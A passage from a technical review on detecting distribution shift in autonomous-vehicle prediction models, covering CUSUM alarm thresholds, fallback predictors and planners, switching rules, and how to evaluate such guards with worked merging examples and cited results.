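Making false alarms rarer adds little delay, because the threshold grows with the logarithm of the interval between them. Raising that interval from 10,000 encounters to 100,000 adds only about ten encounters to the delay. By comparison, the guard described at the start, which raises an alarm at ten refusals in the last 20 encounters, would raise a false alarm about once every 1,200 encounters at home.

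The guarantee is also conservative, because the sum usually jumps past the threshold instead of landing on it and spends much of its time at zero. By a standard approximation, the true average interval between false alarms in this example is roughly 90,000 encounters. A developer who simulates the guard could lower the threshold to about 7, which would keep about 10,000 encounters between false alarms and cut the delay to about 31 encounters.

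### Smaller shifts and unknown ones

The delay is inversely proportional to the divergence (*Robust Quickest Correlation Change Detection in High-Dimensional Random Vectors*, 2024), and the divergence shrinks quickly as the two rates approach each other. The table fixes the home rate at 20% and the threshold at 9.21, and assumes the guard is given the new rate.

| Refusal rate in the new city | Average gain per encounter | Delay in encounters |
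|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.583 | 16 |
| 50% | 0.223 | 41 |
| 40% | 0.105 | 88 |
| 30% | 0.028 | about 330 |
| 25% | 0.007 | about 1,250 |

When a shift is small, halving it roughly quadruples the detection delay. A car that makes four such merges an hour would need about 310 hours to detect a rise from 20% to 25%.

The developer doesn't know the new rate in advance. If the sum is designed for 50% and the true rate is 30%, the average step is 0.3 × 0.916 − 0.7 × 0.470 = −0.054. The sum then tends to fall, as it does at home, and reaches the threshold only through a run of chance refusals. That takes about 650 encounters, roughly twice as long as with a sum designed for 30%.

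The safer choice is to design for the smallest shift that matters. A sum designed for 30% adds 0.405 for a refusal and subtracts 0.134 for a yield, so it tends to rise at any refusal rate above about 25%. If the true rate is 50%, it takes about 68 encounters to raise the alarm instead of 41. The guard can also run both sums side by side. Setting the threshold for each sum at ln(20,000) = 9.90 still guarantees 10,000 encounters between false alarms from the pair. The delays are then about 44 encounters at a refusal rate of 50% and 350 at 30%.

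The home rate is an estimate too, with a standard error of 1.3 percentage points. If the true rate were 22%, the sum designed for 50% would average under 30,000 encounters between false alarms, instead of roughly 90,000.

### Encounters that are not independent

These figures all assume that encounters are independent of one another. But in the earlier example with trips of ten encounters, outcomes in the same trip had a correlation of 0.1. By a rough calculation, that correlation cuts the average interval between false alarms from about 90,000 encounters to between 1,000 and 2,000, far below the supposed guarantee of 10,000. To restore the guarantee, the developer has to roughly double the threshold, which also doubles the delay.

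The dependence between frames is much stronger. A driver who holds speed for three seconds appears in 30 frames but has made only one decision. If the guard counted each frame as a separate refusal, it would add 30 × 0.916 = 27.5 and raise an alarm at the first driver who did not yield. *Assurance Monitoring in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, a set of slides by Koutsoukos, describes this problem in a simulated emergency-braking system. Because successive camera images are correlated, a statistic that accumulates evidence over them keeps growing even on images like those in the training data. The remedy there is to accumulate evidence only over a short sliding window.

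The simplest remedy for a guard that counts refusals is to count each encounter once and calibrate the threshold on whole trips from home. For dependent observations, *Quickest Change Detection* cites lower limits on the delay and algorithms that approach those limits as false alarms become rare.

### Tests on recorded traffic

Most of the direct evidence on CUSUM for behaviour models comes from one research group. *Building Real-time Awareness of Out-of-distribution in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (Guo, Banerjee and colleagues, 2024) applies CUSUM to the prediction errors of a learned model. At each time step, the method measures the error for one nearby vehicle, divides the probability of that error after a shift by its probability before the shift, and adds the logarithm of this ratio to a running total. It models the errors before and after the shift with separate distributions,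 each a mixture of two bell curves.

The experiments used two neural prediction models and three datasets: NGSIM from American highways, ApolloScape from Beijing, and nuScenes. Each shift was created by moving one point in a vehicle's recorded past by a small, physically plausible amount, using a method designed to make prediction models fail. The average displacement error rose by 35% to 165%, depending on the model and dataset.

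The delay depended on how much information the detector had. The figures below are for ApolloScape, with every method set to the same mean time to a false alarm.

| Method | Average delay in steps |
|---|---|
| CUSUM, both distributions known | 3 |
| CUSUM, only mean and variance known after the shift | 5 |
| CUSUM, only mean and variance known before and after | 8 |
| Z-score (distance from a moving average) | 15 |
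| Chi-square test | 50 |

Guo and colleagues also tested a version for an unknown shift, which assumes only the shift's minimum size. When the true shift was 2.5, a detector designed for a shift of 1 detected it, while detectors designed for 5 and 10 did not.

In one worked example, the threshold was 7 and the alarm came 14 steps after the shift. Even if errors were independent, a threshold of 7 guarantees only about 1,100 steps between false alarms, which is under two minutes at ten steps a second. One false alarm in 100 hours would require a threshold of about 15. The delays also exclude a wait that comes before them. The error of a 12-step prediction, the length used for nuScenes, is complete only after 12 more steps. (Checking a prediction after five steps is quicker but less accurate, as the tests on roundabouts showed.)

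#### Easy and hard driving

Some driving is harder to predict, which a single home distribution does not capture. Guo and Su (2025), in *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles*, found that prediction errors alternate between a low mode and a high one. The high mode contained 6% of one model's errors on NGSIM and 42% of another model's errors on ApolloScape. Their detector estimates the current mode from the latest error, then uses a separate sum and threshold for each mode.

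In simulated sequences where the modes persisted for a while, the average delay fell from 18.7 steps with ordinary CUSUM to 11.2, and the mean time to a false alarm rose from about 1,200 steps to about 2,200. When the mode never changed, the delay fell by only half a step. In a separate test, the delay was 8.2 steps when the new distribution was known and 12.4 when it was unknown, at a false-alarm rate of about 0.035. By the paper's definition, that rate means one false alarm every 29 steps, so this test must have used either a far more sensitive setting than the first or a different measure.

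The design could miss the shift in the merging example. A refusal produces a large error, and the detector may assign that error to the high mode, where large errors are normal. If refusals rise from 20% to 50% but the errors stay the same size, only the share of time in the high mode changes, and neither of the two sums measures that share.

*Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (Guo and Su, 2026) addresses changes of this kind. It treats the home errors as a hidden Markov model, in which an unobserved state switches between the low and high modes with fixed probabilities. The probability of a switch at each step was 0.15 to 0.32 on highways and 0.5 to 0.9 in cities. The detector takes blocks of 50 errors, compares pairs of consecutive errors with pairs from home, and adds up the excess distance in a CUSUM. It can therefore respond to a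 change in how often the modes switch as well as to larger errors, and it needs no model of the new distribution.

The tests again perturbed trajectories, this time moving points by up to 1 metre and about 0.5 metres on average. The new detector's delay was 17.5 steps, compared with 26.9 for the mode-aware version and 36.2 for the 2024 method. These delays are for a mean time to a false alarm of "≈ 2", given without a unit. If that is a base-10 logarithm, as in the 2025 paper, it means a false alarm every 100 steps on average. A delay of 17.5 steps is also hard to reconcile with a detector that updates once every 50 steps, although the sliding window mentioned in a note on computation might explain it. When the 2024 method for unknown shifts assumed the right minimum shift, it did about as well as the new detector, with a delay of 16.4 steps compared with 16.7.

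Delays from different papers in the series are not comparable. For example, the same model's home error on NGSIM is 4.35 metres in the 2024 paper and 0.73 metres in the 2026 paper.

#### No test crossed a border

None of the three papers tests a real change of country or city, although the researchers could have used nuScenes to train in Boston and test in Singapore. Their perturbations change the recorded past that the model takes as input but not what the driver did next, so they test an artificial shift in the input rather than a change in how drivers behave.

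A real move between cities could take much longer to detect. In Manas and colleagues' comparison within nuScenes, a model trained in Boston had an average error of 4.50 metres there and 4.82 metres in Singapore. If individual errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4 metres (both invented simplifications), the divergence is (0.32 / 4)² / 2 = 0.0032, and a threshold of 9.21 gives a delay of about 2,900 independent predictions. For the model trained in Singapore, whose error was 4.43 metres there and 5.36 metres in Boston, the delay would be about 340 predictions. A guard that monitors average error may therefore need hundreds or thousands of road users to detect a new city, while one that counts refusals might need dozens of merges.

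### Proving a bound on cost at home

A different approach measures how badly the robot performs its task, expressed as a cost. In *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning*, Farid, Veer and colleagues (2021) first prove an upper limit on a robot's average cost in conditions like those in training. If the costs in a new place clearly exceed this limit, the conditions must have changed in a way that harms performance.

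The limit comes from PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds how well a learned system will do on new data from the same source. It has the form

limit = average training cost + √( [D + ln(2√m / (δ/2)³)] / 2m )

Here *m* is the number of training environments, and δ is the accepted probability that the limit is wrong. *D* measures how far training moved the control policy from a starting distribution fixed before anyone saw the data. After *n* trials in the new place, let *g* be the amount by which the average cost exceeds the limit. If conditions had not become worse, the probability of costs this high would be at most exp(−2n·g²). The detector raises an alarm when this value falls below a chosen level α, which takes

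n = ln(1/α) / (2g²)

trials. A second version of the test uses confidence intervals and guarantees maximum rates for both kinds of error. It can conclude that conditions are worse than at home, that they are not, or that the data do not settle the question.

The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- the training environments are independent draws from one distribution, and so are the new ones
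- every cost lies between 0 and 1
- the robot can measure the cost after each trial
- the developer fixes the number of trials in advance

The last assumption matters because a guard that repeated the test after every trip and stopped at the first positive result would exceed its stated rate of false alarms. Farid and colleagues leave a continuously running version to future work.

In one experiment, a robot arm was trained to grasp 500 simulated mugs, with a proven failure rate of at most 10% and δ at 1%. When bowls replaced the mugs, the change was so drastic that the detector raised an alarm after only four trials in simulation and three on the real arm. At a level of 5%, the formula requires two trials if every grasp fails, but 150 if the average cost is only 0.1 above the limit.

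With a real drone, batches of ten flights were enough to detect a strong artificial wind, which the drone's depth images could not show. The detector did not reach the required confidence for a course with narrower gaps between obstacles. In a simulation where the obstacles looked different but average performance was almost the same, it flagged 0.1% of batches, while two existing detectors flagged 100% and 98.6%.

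Farid and colleagues mention a car in a new city as motivation but did not test any cars. In the merging example, an abandoned merge could have a loss of 1 and a completed merge a loss of 0. With 1,000 home encounters and δ at 1%, the square root is at least 0.10, so the provable limit is no lower than 30%. At a refusal rate of 50%, the excess over that limit is 0.2, and a test at the 5% level needs 38 merges. If the developer instead sets aside 1,000 home encounters that the model never trained on, a simpler inequality gives a limit of about 25%, and the test needs 24 merges.

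These numbers are similar to the 41 encounters for CUSUM but not directly comparable, because a 5% test gives one result for one batch, while CUSUM runs continuously with at least 10,000 encounters between false alarms. The test based on costs has the advantage of accounting for uncertainty in the home rate and assuming nothing about the new one. It suits a planned trial in a new city, after which CUSUM can monitor the daily service.

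### What people are exposed to before the alarm

The car starts about 41 merges before the alarm and abandons about 20 of them, 12 more than it would have abandoned at home. Each time it abandons a merge, its passengers feel the braking, and the driver in the next lane and anyone following have to react. At four merges an hour, the alarm comes after about ten hours of driving. Until then, a safety driver, if there is one, has to be ready to intervene, while passengers in a driverless car depend on its collision avoidance.

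Even a delay of a few frames can matter when a single prediction fails. A delay of fourteen steps lasts 1.4 seconds at ten steps a second and 7 seconds at two. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers about 19 metres in 1.4 seconds and about 97 metres in 7 seconds.

A fleet can shorten the delay in detecting a population shift by adding every car's encounters to one sum. If 100 cars each make four merges an hour, together they reach 41 encounters in about six minutes. They also reach 10,000 encounters in 25 hours, so the original threshold would allow a false alarm about once a day. To keep false alarms 2,500 hours apart, as for a single car, the operator needs to raise the threshold to ln(1,000,000) = 13.8. The delay is then 62 encounters, or about nine minutes.

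If each car relied on its own guard, the 100 cars would abandon about 2,050 merges before all of them had raised an alarm. With a shared sum, they would abandon about 31. If one abandoned merge in 1,000 led to a collision (an invented figure), we would expect about two collisions with separate guards and 0.03 with a shared sum.

Sharing data between cars has a drawback. Cars on the road at the same time drive in the same weather and rush hour, so nine minutes of data from 100 cars reflects conditions during those nine minutes more than conditions in the city generally. An alarm based on that data may still be right for that period.

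The other drawback is that a citywide sum, like any broad reference group, can hide a local shift. Suppose one district has a tenth of the merges, and drivers refuse 50% of the time there and 20% of the time elsewhere. The citywide rate is then 23%, which is too low to raise even the sum designed for a 30% rate. The operator can run a separate sum for each of ten districts and raise the threshold by ln(10) to allow for the extra chances of a false alarm. Detecting the shift then takes about 72 encounters in the affected district, which takes the fleet 1.8 hours.

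## Choosing what takes over, and when to switch back

When a guard disconnects the learned model, something else has to predict the traffic or drive the car around the same people whose behavior the model got wrong. In their survey of motion prediction, Wang and colleagues include a step for assessing how severe a shift is, after detecting it and before triggering a fallback. This helps because some fallbacks give up much more than others. The table starts with the fallback that gives up least.

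| Fallback | What the service gives up | What it still assumes about local people |
|---|---|---|
| Constant-velocity prediction | Manoeuvres that need someone to make room | They keep their present speed and direction for a few seconds |
| Rule-based predictor or planner | Habits that no rule describes | They follow lanes, signs and priority rules |
| Wider safety margins | Speed, and the smaller gaps in traffic | They leave the extra space open |
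| Request to a human | Uninterrupted driverless service | Their behaviour leaves time for an answer |
| Controlled stop | The trip | Drivers behind notice a stopping car and can avoid it |

### What can go wrong with each fallback

Constant-velocity prediction extends each road user's present motion in a straight line. It suits the merging example because it predicts that no driver will make room. It works much less well for a pedestrian standing at the kerb, because it predicts that the person will stay there, which is dangerous in a city where people step out into short gaps.

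Waiting for gaps also becomes expensive in dense traffic. Suppose a car has stopped at the end of a slip road and needs a gap of *T* seconds, while cars in the next lane pass at random at a rate of λ per second. The mean wait is

(e^(λT) − 1 − λT) / λ

The wait for a 6-second gap is about 13 seconds if a car passes every 3 seconds on average, and about 74 seconds if one passes every 1.5 seconds. A car with this fallback could get stuck in places where drivers depend on one another to make room.

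A rule-based predictor can fail for the same reason as the learned model. The fallback that Sun and colleagues tested on roundabouts places a driver's short-term goal at the next stop sign, if there is one, so it will be wrong about drivers who roll through. They also fitted its weights to the same recordings as the neural model. Veer, Sharma and Pavone point out in *Multi-Predictor Fusion* (2023) that a predictor strictly bound to traffic law forecasts the wrong path whenever someone breaks it. Their version ranks its rules, so a predicted driver may break the speed limit to avoid a collision, but it still predicts that drivers will follow the nearest lane.

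A developer can check for this shared weakness by running the proposed fallback on the encounters that set off the alarm. If the fallback mispredicts the same drivers, it is a poor choice for that city.

Wider margins help only while other people respect them. Where drivers fill any gap they see, the car will have to keep dropping back to restore the margin.

*Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* (Filos, Tigas and colleagues, 2020) describes a planner that queries an expert driver when it is too uncertain to suggest a safe action, and then adapts to the answer. Asking a human could work when the road is blocked, but it is too slow when another driver is closing a gap. A remote operator who learned to drive in the home city may also share the model's expectations.

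A controlled stop needs predictions too. Braking from 50 km/h at a gentle 2 metres per second squared takes about 7 seconds and 48 metres, and the car then becomes an obstacle for everyone behind it.

### Falling back to a straight line

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Prediction Ensemble*, paired a neural prediction model called MTR with constant-velocity prediction. A second network, the router, scores both predictions in each scene, and the system uses the one with the higher score. Li and colleagues trained the router alongside MTR, using predictions that MTR made throughout its training. They compared each with the constant-velocity prediction for the same vehicle and labelled the one closer to the true path as the better one. MTR predicts badly early in training, so the router had plenty of bad predictions to learn from without any outside data.

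The table gives average displacement errors in metres, counting the closest path when a model proposes six. Predictions ran eight seconds ahead.

| Predictor | Trained on Waymo, tested on Argoverse | Trained on Argoverse, tested on Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Neural model | 6.85 | 5.03 |
| Constant velocity (no training) | 3.27 | 6.57 |
| Switch on disagreement among three neural models | 4.19 | 6.15 |
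| Switch by learned router | 3.05 | 4.41 |
| Neural model trained on the test dataset | 0.41 | 0.75 |

On Argoverse, a straight-line, constant-velocity prediction had less than half the error of the transferred neural model, even though the neural model was allowed six predictions and the straight line only one. On the Waymo data, the straight line did worse. The Waymo recordings contain more turns, which a straight line cannot follow. (The paper's discussion reverses the transfer direction in which constant velocity won, but its table shows the correct one.) A simple fallback is therefore not always safer, and a developer has to test it on the kind of traffic where it will take over.

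The router beat both of its components in both directions. Switching based on disagreement gave a larger error in each direction than using the better component all the time. Sun and colleagues found a similar weakness in their ensemble.

Switching reduced prediction errors, but the router's errors were still six to seven times those of a locally trained model, because it can only choose between two predictions that may both be poor. On Argoverse, none of the router's proposed paths ended close enough to the true endpoint in 54% of cases, compared with 6% for the local model, so the router was not a usable predictor.

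When all the test data came from the training dataset, the router made predictions slightly worse. Its benefit also depended on how far ahead the system predicted, with error falling by only 4% one time step ahead but by 57% over eight seconds. Both datasets come from American cities and differ in format, so none of these figures measures how the router would perform across a national border.

### When to leave the fallback on

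If shifted conditions are common enough, an operator does better to use the fallback all the time than to rely on the learned model. In the new-exits experiment by Sun and colleagues, the errors of the neural model and the fallback were 0.527 and 0.721 metres at home, and 2.965 and 0.80 under shift. If a share *p* of cases is shifted, the average errors are equal when

0.527(1 − p) + 2.965p = 0.721(1 − p) + 0.80p

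Compared with the learned model, the fallback adds 0.194 metres of error in each home case and removes 2.165 metres in each shifted one. The two have equal average error when the share of shifted cases is p = 0.194 / (0.194 + 2.165), or about 8%. Above that share, always using the fallback gives the lower average error.

The break-even point varies widely with the kind of shift. The same calculation gives about 7% for the experiment with noisy positions and about 42% for the one with new maps, where the neural model performed better.

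With new exits, switching to the fallback when the ensemble's models disagree does better than the unguarded neural model once about 1% of cases are shifted, but above about 27% it does worse than always using the fallback. Switching with the classifier of bad predictions does better than always using the fallback at any share of shifted cases, because its error was lower on both shifted and unshifted cases. A weak guard is therefore worth having when shifts are occasional, but in a new city, where most encounters with other drivers may be shifted, it can be worse than using no learned model.

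### Why average error is a poor stand-in for crash risk

All these calculations treat a metre of error as equally bad in any direction. In the merging example, where half the drivers in the new city refuse to yield, the learned model gives yielding a probability of 0.8. Some countries require drivers to let merging cars in where a lane ends. A rule-based predictor built on such a law would put the probability at 1, while constant-velocity prediction in effect puts it at 0.

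The average squared error is 0.34 for the learned model and 0.5 for both fallbacks, the rule-based predictor and constant velocity. By this measure, the learned model should stay in use and the fallbacks are equally bad. But the fallbacks have opposite effects on merging. The car starts every merge and abandons half of them when it uses the rule-based predictor, whereas it waits for a gap that needs no cooperation when it assumes constant velocity.

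A predictor with a lower average error can also make larger errors in its worst cases. Veer and colleagues tested a rule-based predictor on a dataset from the ride-hailing company Lyft. Its mean error in final position was 5.4 metres, compared with 6.0 for a neural model. But in the worst tenth of cases, its error averaged 18.2 metres, compared with 13.2 for the neural model. The rule-based predictor picks only one lane for each vehicle, so it can predict a right turn for a driver who turns left.

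Patrikar, Veer and colleagues (2024) measured both error and collisions in *RuleFuser* for planners that choose the vehicle's own path. They trained a learned planner on nuPlan recordings from Boston or Singapore and tested it in both cities. "Error" below is the average distance between the three-second plan and the path the human driver took. "Collisions" is the share of plans that would have hit another road user moving as recorded.

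| Planner | Singapore: error | Singapore: collisions | Boston: error | Boston: collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, trained in the same city | 0.44 m | 0.39% | 0.41 m | 0.76% |
| Learned, trained in the other city | 0.76 m | 0.59% | 0.57 m | 1.05% |
| Rule-based | 1.08 m | 0.36% | 1.04 m | 1.12% |
| RuleFuser, using data from the other city | 0.96 m | 0.34% | 0.85 m | 0.90% |

In Singapore, the rule-based planner imitated human drivers least accurately but had fewer collisions than either learned planner. A guard that chose the planner with the lowest average error would have picked the transferred model, whose collision rate was more than 50% higher than the rule-based planner's.

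In Boston, where scenes contained more than three times as many neighbouring vehicles, the rule-based planner collided most. Patrikar and colleagues traced this to its assumption that everyone else keeps a constant velocity. In one case, the planner moved off too slowly because it had not predicted what the car behind would do. A real driver behind might have braked, but the other vehicles in this test replay their recorded paths and cannot react. The test therefore shows which plans conflict with what people did, but it can't tell us how many crashes would follow.

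### Mixing predictions instead of switching

RuleFuser, the last row of the table, shifts weight gradually between its two planners. Both start from the same candidate paths. The rule-based planner scores each path against seven ranked rules, with avoiding collisions first and following the route last. RuleFuser turns the scores into imaginary past observations, or pseudo-counts. The neural network then estimates how much evidence the training data contain for each path in a scene like this one, also as a count. RuleFuser adds the two and picks the path with the highest total:

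probability of path *k* = (rule count *k* + evidence *k*) / (sum of all counts)

Suppose the car can take two paths, "merge" and "wait", and the rules contribute 10 and 90 counts to them. In a familiar scene the network might add 320 and 80, which gives merging a probability of 330 / 500 = 66%. In an unfamiliar scene it adds only a twentieth as much, 16 and 4, so the probability of merging drops to 26 / 120 = 22% and the car waits. These counts are invented, but the measured evidence did fall outside each model's home city, by about two thirds for the Boston model in Singapore but by only a fifth for the Singapore model in Boston.

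RuleFuser had the lowest collision rate in both transfer tests and did better than a mixture with fixed weights. However, its driving was less human-like than the learned planner's in the city where it was trained. In Boston, the version trained there had an error of 0.70 metres, compared with 0.41 metres for the learned planner alone, and their collision rates were almost the same.

However, like a novelty score, RuleFuser misses changes in driver behavior in familiar scenes. If local drivers yield less often in such a scene, it will still give merging a 66% probability.

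Multi-Predictor Fusion avoids this by using outcomes. For each road user, Veer and colleagues keep a weight *w* for the learned predictor and 1 − *w* for the rule-based one, and update them every half second. If *R* is the ratio of how well the two predicted the latest position, the new odds are

[R · w / (1 − w)]^η

The method then moves the weight 2% of the way back to its starting value of one half, in case the person's behaviour changes.

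With η = 1, if the evidence favours the rules by a factor of *e* (about 2.7) at every step, the learned predictor's weight drops to about 2%. If the evidence then reverses, the weight is back above one half in four steps, or two seconds. Without the pull towards one half, recovery would take as long as the earlier decline.

Veer and colleagues set η to 0.1 in their main tests, and at that value the same evidence moves the weight only from 50% to about 47%. Consistent with this small shift, the fused predictor's mean error on nuPlan, nuScenes and Lyft was close to the plain average of its two components' errors. On nuPlan it was 1.94 metres, compared with 2.38 and 1.66 for the components. Most of the fused predictor's benefit seems to come from the variety of its 20 proposed paths. On nuPlan, the closest of these was on average 0.54 metres from the true path, compared with 0.87 for the neural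 predictor and 0.96 for the rules.

The weights also reset to one half at the start of each recording of a road user. By the time a driver has refused to yield, the encounter is nearly over, and the updated weights are not carried over to the next driver. An operator could fix that by setting the starting weight from the guard's pooled count for the city.

### Widening predictions and planning for the worst

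Another approach keeps the model but reduces confidence in it. In *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) use how rational a person appears under a model to measure how well the model describes that person. When the person's actions look irrational, the robot quickly makes its predictions more uncertain. They combined these predictions with limits on how far the robot can stray from its planned path to bound the probability of a collision, and demonstrated the method with a quadcopter flying around a person.

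The predictor of Sun and colleagues contains a number β that can play this role. It gives each path a probability proportional to e^(−β · cost), so a small β means that people follow the model only loosely. In the merging example, let β = 1 correspond to the learned odds of 4 to 1 for yielding. Other values change the odds to 4^β:

- β = 1 gives a yielding probability of 0.80
- β = 0.61 gives 0.70, where the planner stops starting merges
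- β = 0.5 gives 0.67
- β = 0 gives 0.50

Lowering β moves the prediction towards treating both choices as equally likely, rather than towards how local drivers behave. In a city where 70% of drivers refuse to let the car merge, the predicted chance that a driver will let it in never falls below 0.50, though it should be 0.30. A prediction of 0.50 is still low enough to stop the merges here. Widening the predictions too far makes every path look unsafe, and the car does not move.

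Robust imitative planning, the method of Filos and colleagues, uses an ensemble of models that each rate how likely an expert driver would be to follow a given plan. The planner chooses the plan whose lowest rating is highest. If three models rate merging at 0.7, 0.6 and 0.05 and waiting at 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, the car waits, because the lowest rating for waiting is 0.3 and the lowest for merging is 0.05. On nuScenes recordings from Boston, this reduced the average error to 3.29 metres, from 3.64 for a comparable single-model method. The standard training set for that test contains both Boston and Singapore, so the test did not measure performance in a new city.

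Planning for the most pessimistic model fails when all the models have learned the same pattern. In the merging example, the most pessimistic of the five one-parameter models would typically put the probability of yielding at about 0.785, so the car would still merge.

These gentler methods keep more of what the learned model gets right than switching it off does. But RuleFuser and robust imitative planning react only to unfamiliar scenes or disagreement, so they cannot replace a guard that counts outcomes. A hard switch is also easier to test, because engineers examine two systems rather than every mixture of them. For a city where people yield less, a sensible compromise is to disconnect only the part that has failed. The planner stops relying on anyone to make room but still uses the model to predict, for example, who will turn at a junction.

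### Switching towards the learned planner

*SAH-Drive* (Fan, Cui and colleagues, 2025) does the reverse, using a rule-based planner for ordinary driving and a learned one in rare situations. The rule-based planner cannot change lanes, so it stops behind an illegally parked car and stays there.

On interPlan, a set of simulated rare situations scored from 0 to 100, the rule-based planner scored 42, the learned planner 62 and the combination of the two 64. In the overtaking situations, the rule-based planner scored 9 and the combination 78. On a set of ordinary scenes, the combination scored 90 and the rule-based planner 92. The learned planner controlled the car for 7% of an ordinary example drive and 43% of one that required overtaking.

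These results conflict with the usual assumption that a guard should fall back on rules whenever anything is unusual. Although a learned model can fail when people behave unusually, rules can fail too when the road itself is unusual. A guard that switches to rules in both cases would leave a car stuck behind a parked van even when everyone around it is behaving as expected.

SAH-Drive's switching rule is less suitable as a safeguard. Two thresholds sort each planner's score into excellent, ordinary or poor. If only one plan is poor, the other planner drives. If neither is poor, the choice depends on weights that record past performance. If both are poor, the learned planner drives and tries to get the car out of the situation, whereas a guard meant to limit harm would slow or stop the car. The scores also come from simulating each plan among other vehicles, so a bad merge can score well if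 the simulation wrongly predicts how local drivers behave.

### Switching back during a drive

A guard with a single threshold can alternate rapidly between the two models. Suppose it disconnects the learned model at ten refusals in the last 20 encounters and reconnects it at nine. In the new city the expected count is ten, so the count often moves between nine and ten. If encounters are independent, the guard disconnects and reconnects the learned model about once every 23 encounters.

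Engineers usually prevent this with two thresholds, one for switching off and a stricter one for switching back. SAH-Drive has a related rule that returns control to its rule-based planner after a set number of consecutive excellent scores. The table compares three return rules for the merging example by the average number of encounters before the guard reconnects the learned model. This number should be low after a false alarm at home and high in the new city.

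| Rule for switching back | At home (20% refuse) | In the new city (50% refuse) |
|---|---|---|
| At most 6 refusals in a fresh set of 20 | 22 | about 350 |
| 8 yields in a row | 25 | about 510 |
| A running sum for yielding reaches 9.21 | about 48 | at least 10,000 |

The running sum is the CUSUM from the previous section with its signs reversed. It roughly doubles the wait after a false alarm, but almost rules out switching back to the learned model wrongly. This trade-off is good if the fallback is merely slow, but less so if it leaves the car stranded.

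At four merges an hour, 48 encounters take 12 hours, which is longer than most drives, and the fallback makes such encounters even rarer. Evidence can build up faster if the learned model keeps running without controlling the car while the guard checks its predictions about other drivers' merges. This evidence is less direct, because people may treat an automated car differently from a human driver. It is often more practical to keep the model off for the rest of the trip and consider any wider return in a review of the whole region.

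A minimum dwell time also limits how often the car switches back and forth. If the fallback has to stay on for at least five minutes, the car cannot switch back to the learned model more than 12 times an hour. The minimum should apply only to the fallback, because forcing the car to keep using the learned model for five minutes after switching back would disable the guard when it might be needed most.

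### Handing over in the middle of a merge

The count of refusals rises only when a driver refuses to let the car in, so the alarm always comes during a failed merge, when the car may already be partly in the next lane. If the fallback takes over then, it may have to plan from a position it would never have put the car in. Turning back can be more dangerous than finishing the merge, for instance if another car has moved into the space behind.

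After an alarm about the population, the switch can wait until the car is back in a lane. Until then, ordinary collision avoidance deals with the driver who refused. The guard needed about ten hours of driving to gather its evidence, so a few more seconds make almost no difference. An alarm about a single prediction, such as a path that runs off the road, has to take effect immediately.

Immediate handovers are safe only if the fallback can always take over from where the car is. The same requirement applies to aircraft that use the Simplex architecture. For a merge, the fallback would compute its own plan from the car's current position several times a second. The learned planner could start the merge only if the fallback would have such a plan at every stage. The car would also need a fixed point after which it completes the merge instead of abandoning it.

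There is little evidence on this part of the design. The results given here for the Adaptive Prediction Ensemble, Multi-Predictor Fusion and RuleFuser all come from recordings, so they don't test a change of control in a moving car. SAH-Drive switched planners while driving, but only in simulation, and its scores don't measure the risk of the handover separately.

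## Testing the guard and arguing that it is good enough

A developer who has chosen a score, a threshold and a fallback still has to show that the vehicle drives better with the guard than without it. This requires measuring how many shifts the guard misses, how often it raises a false alarm, how long it takes to detect a shift, and how the driving changes when the fallback takes over. The tests described so far mostly cover the first three, and often only the first two.

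### Errors caught and service lost

A monitor can catch more errors simply by rejecting more of everything, so a test has to count both. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, do this for a program that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They use three measures, each a share of all images:

- safety gain: the program is wrong and the monitor rejects the image
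- residual hazard: the program is wrong and the monitor accepts the image
- availability cost: the program is right and the monitor rejects the image

The program was wrong on 20.2% of 2,212 test images. Dario and colleagues tried three monitors, separately and together. The percentages below are calculated from their figures.

| What the monitor checks | Errors caught | Correct results rejected | All images rejected |
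|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft's position and angle, against stated limits | 23% | 20% | 21% |
| Brightness and similar image statistics, against the training images | 20% | 19% | 19% |
| The program's internal values, against those from correct detections | 20% | 8% | 11% |
| All three | 48% | 39% | 41% |

Rejecting 41% of the images at random would catch about 41% of the errors, so the three monitors together do only slightly better than chance. The check on internal values is the most efficient, since it catches a fifth of the errors while rejecting a ninth of the images.

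The ranking changed when Dario and colleagues corrupted the images. Under heavy noise the program was wrong on 82% of images, and the check on internal values caught only 6% of those errors. The check on image statistics caught them all, but only by rejecting every image. It also rejected nearly every image with mild noise, although the program was still right on 68% of them. Dario and colleagues conclude that these monitors make the program unavailable too often for safety-critical use.

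### What AUROC hides

Most studies of detectors report the AUROC, the chance that a shifted case scores higher than an ordinary one. It is also the area under the curve traced by lowering the threshold and plotting the share of shifted cases caught against the share of ordinary cases flagged.

The AUROC covers every threshold, including those no operator would use. Suppose one score catches 60% of shifted cases with no false alarms but does not separate the remaining 40% from ordinary driving. Its AUROC is 0.80. A second score's detection rate rises in a straight line with its false-alarm rate, reaching 100% when it flags 40% of ordinary cases. Its AUROC is also 0.80. If the operator tolerates false alarms in 1% of ordinary cases, the first score catches at least 60% of shifted cases and the second catches 2.5%.

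AUROC also doesn't depend on how common shifts are. Suppose 2% of driving takes place in shifted conditions, and a guard flags 85% of shifted minutes and 15% of ordinary ones. If the scores for ordinary and shifted driving follow bell curves of equal width, this guard has an AUROC of about 0.93, which looks excellent. But in 1,000 minutes of driving, it flags 17 of the 20 shifted minutes and 147 of the 980 ordinary ones, so only 17 of its 164 alarms, or about 10%, are true. For half the alarms to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 1.7% with detection still at 85%.

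In a new city where half of all driving is shifted, 85% of the same guard's alarms would be true. A test set with equal numbers of shifted and ordinary cases also gives 85%, even if a smaller share of the guard's alarms would be true in daily service.

The harm from false alarms depends on the fallback. In this example, the car uses the fallback in 147 ordinary minutes for every 17 shifted ones. The guard therefore lowers total risk only if the fallback removes more than 8.6 times as much risk in a shifted minute as it adds in an ordinary one. A fallback that stops the car in traffic could easily fall short of that ratio.

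### Grading a guard by the errors it catches

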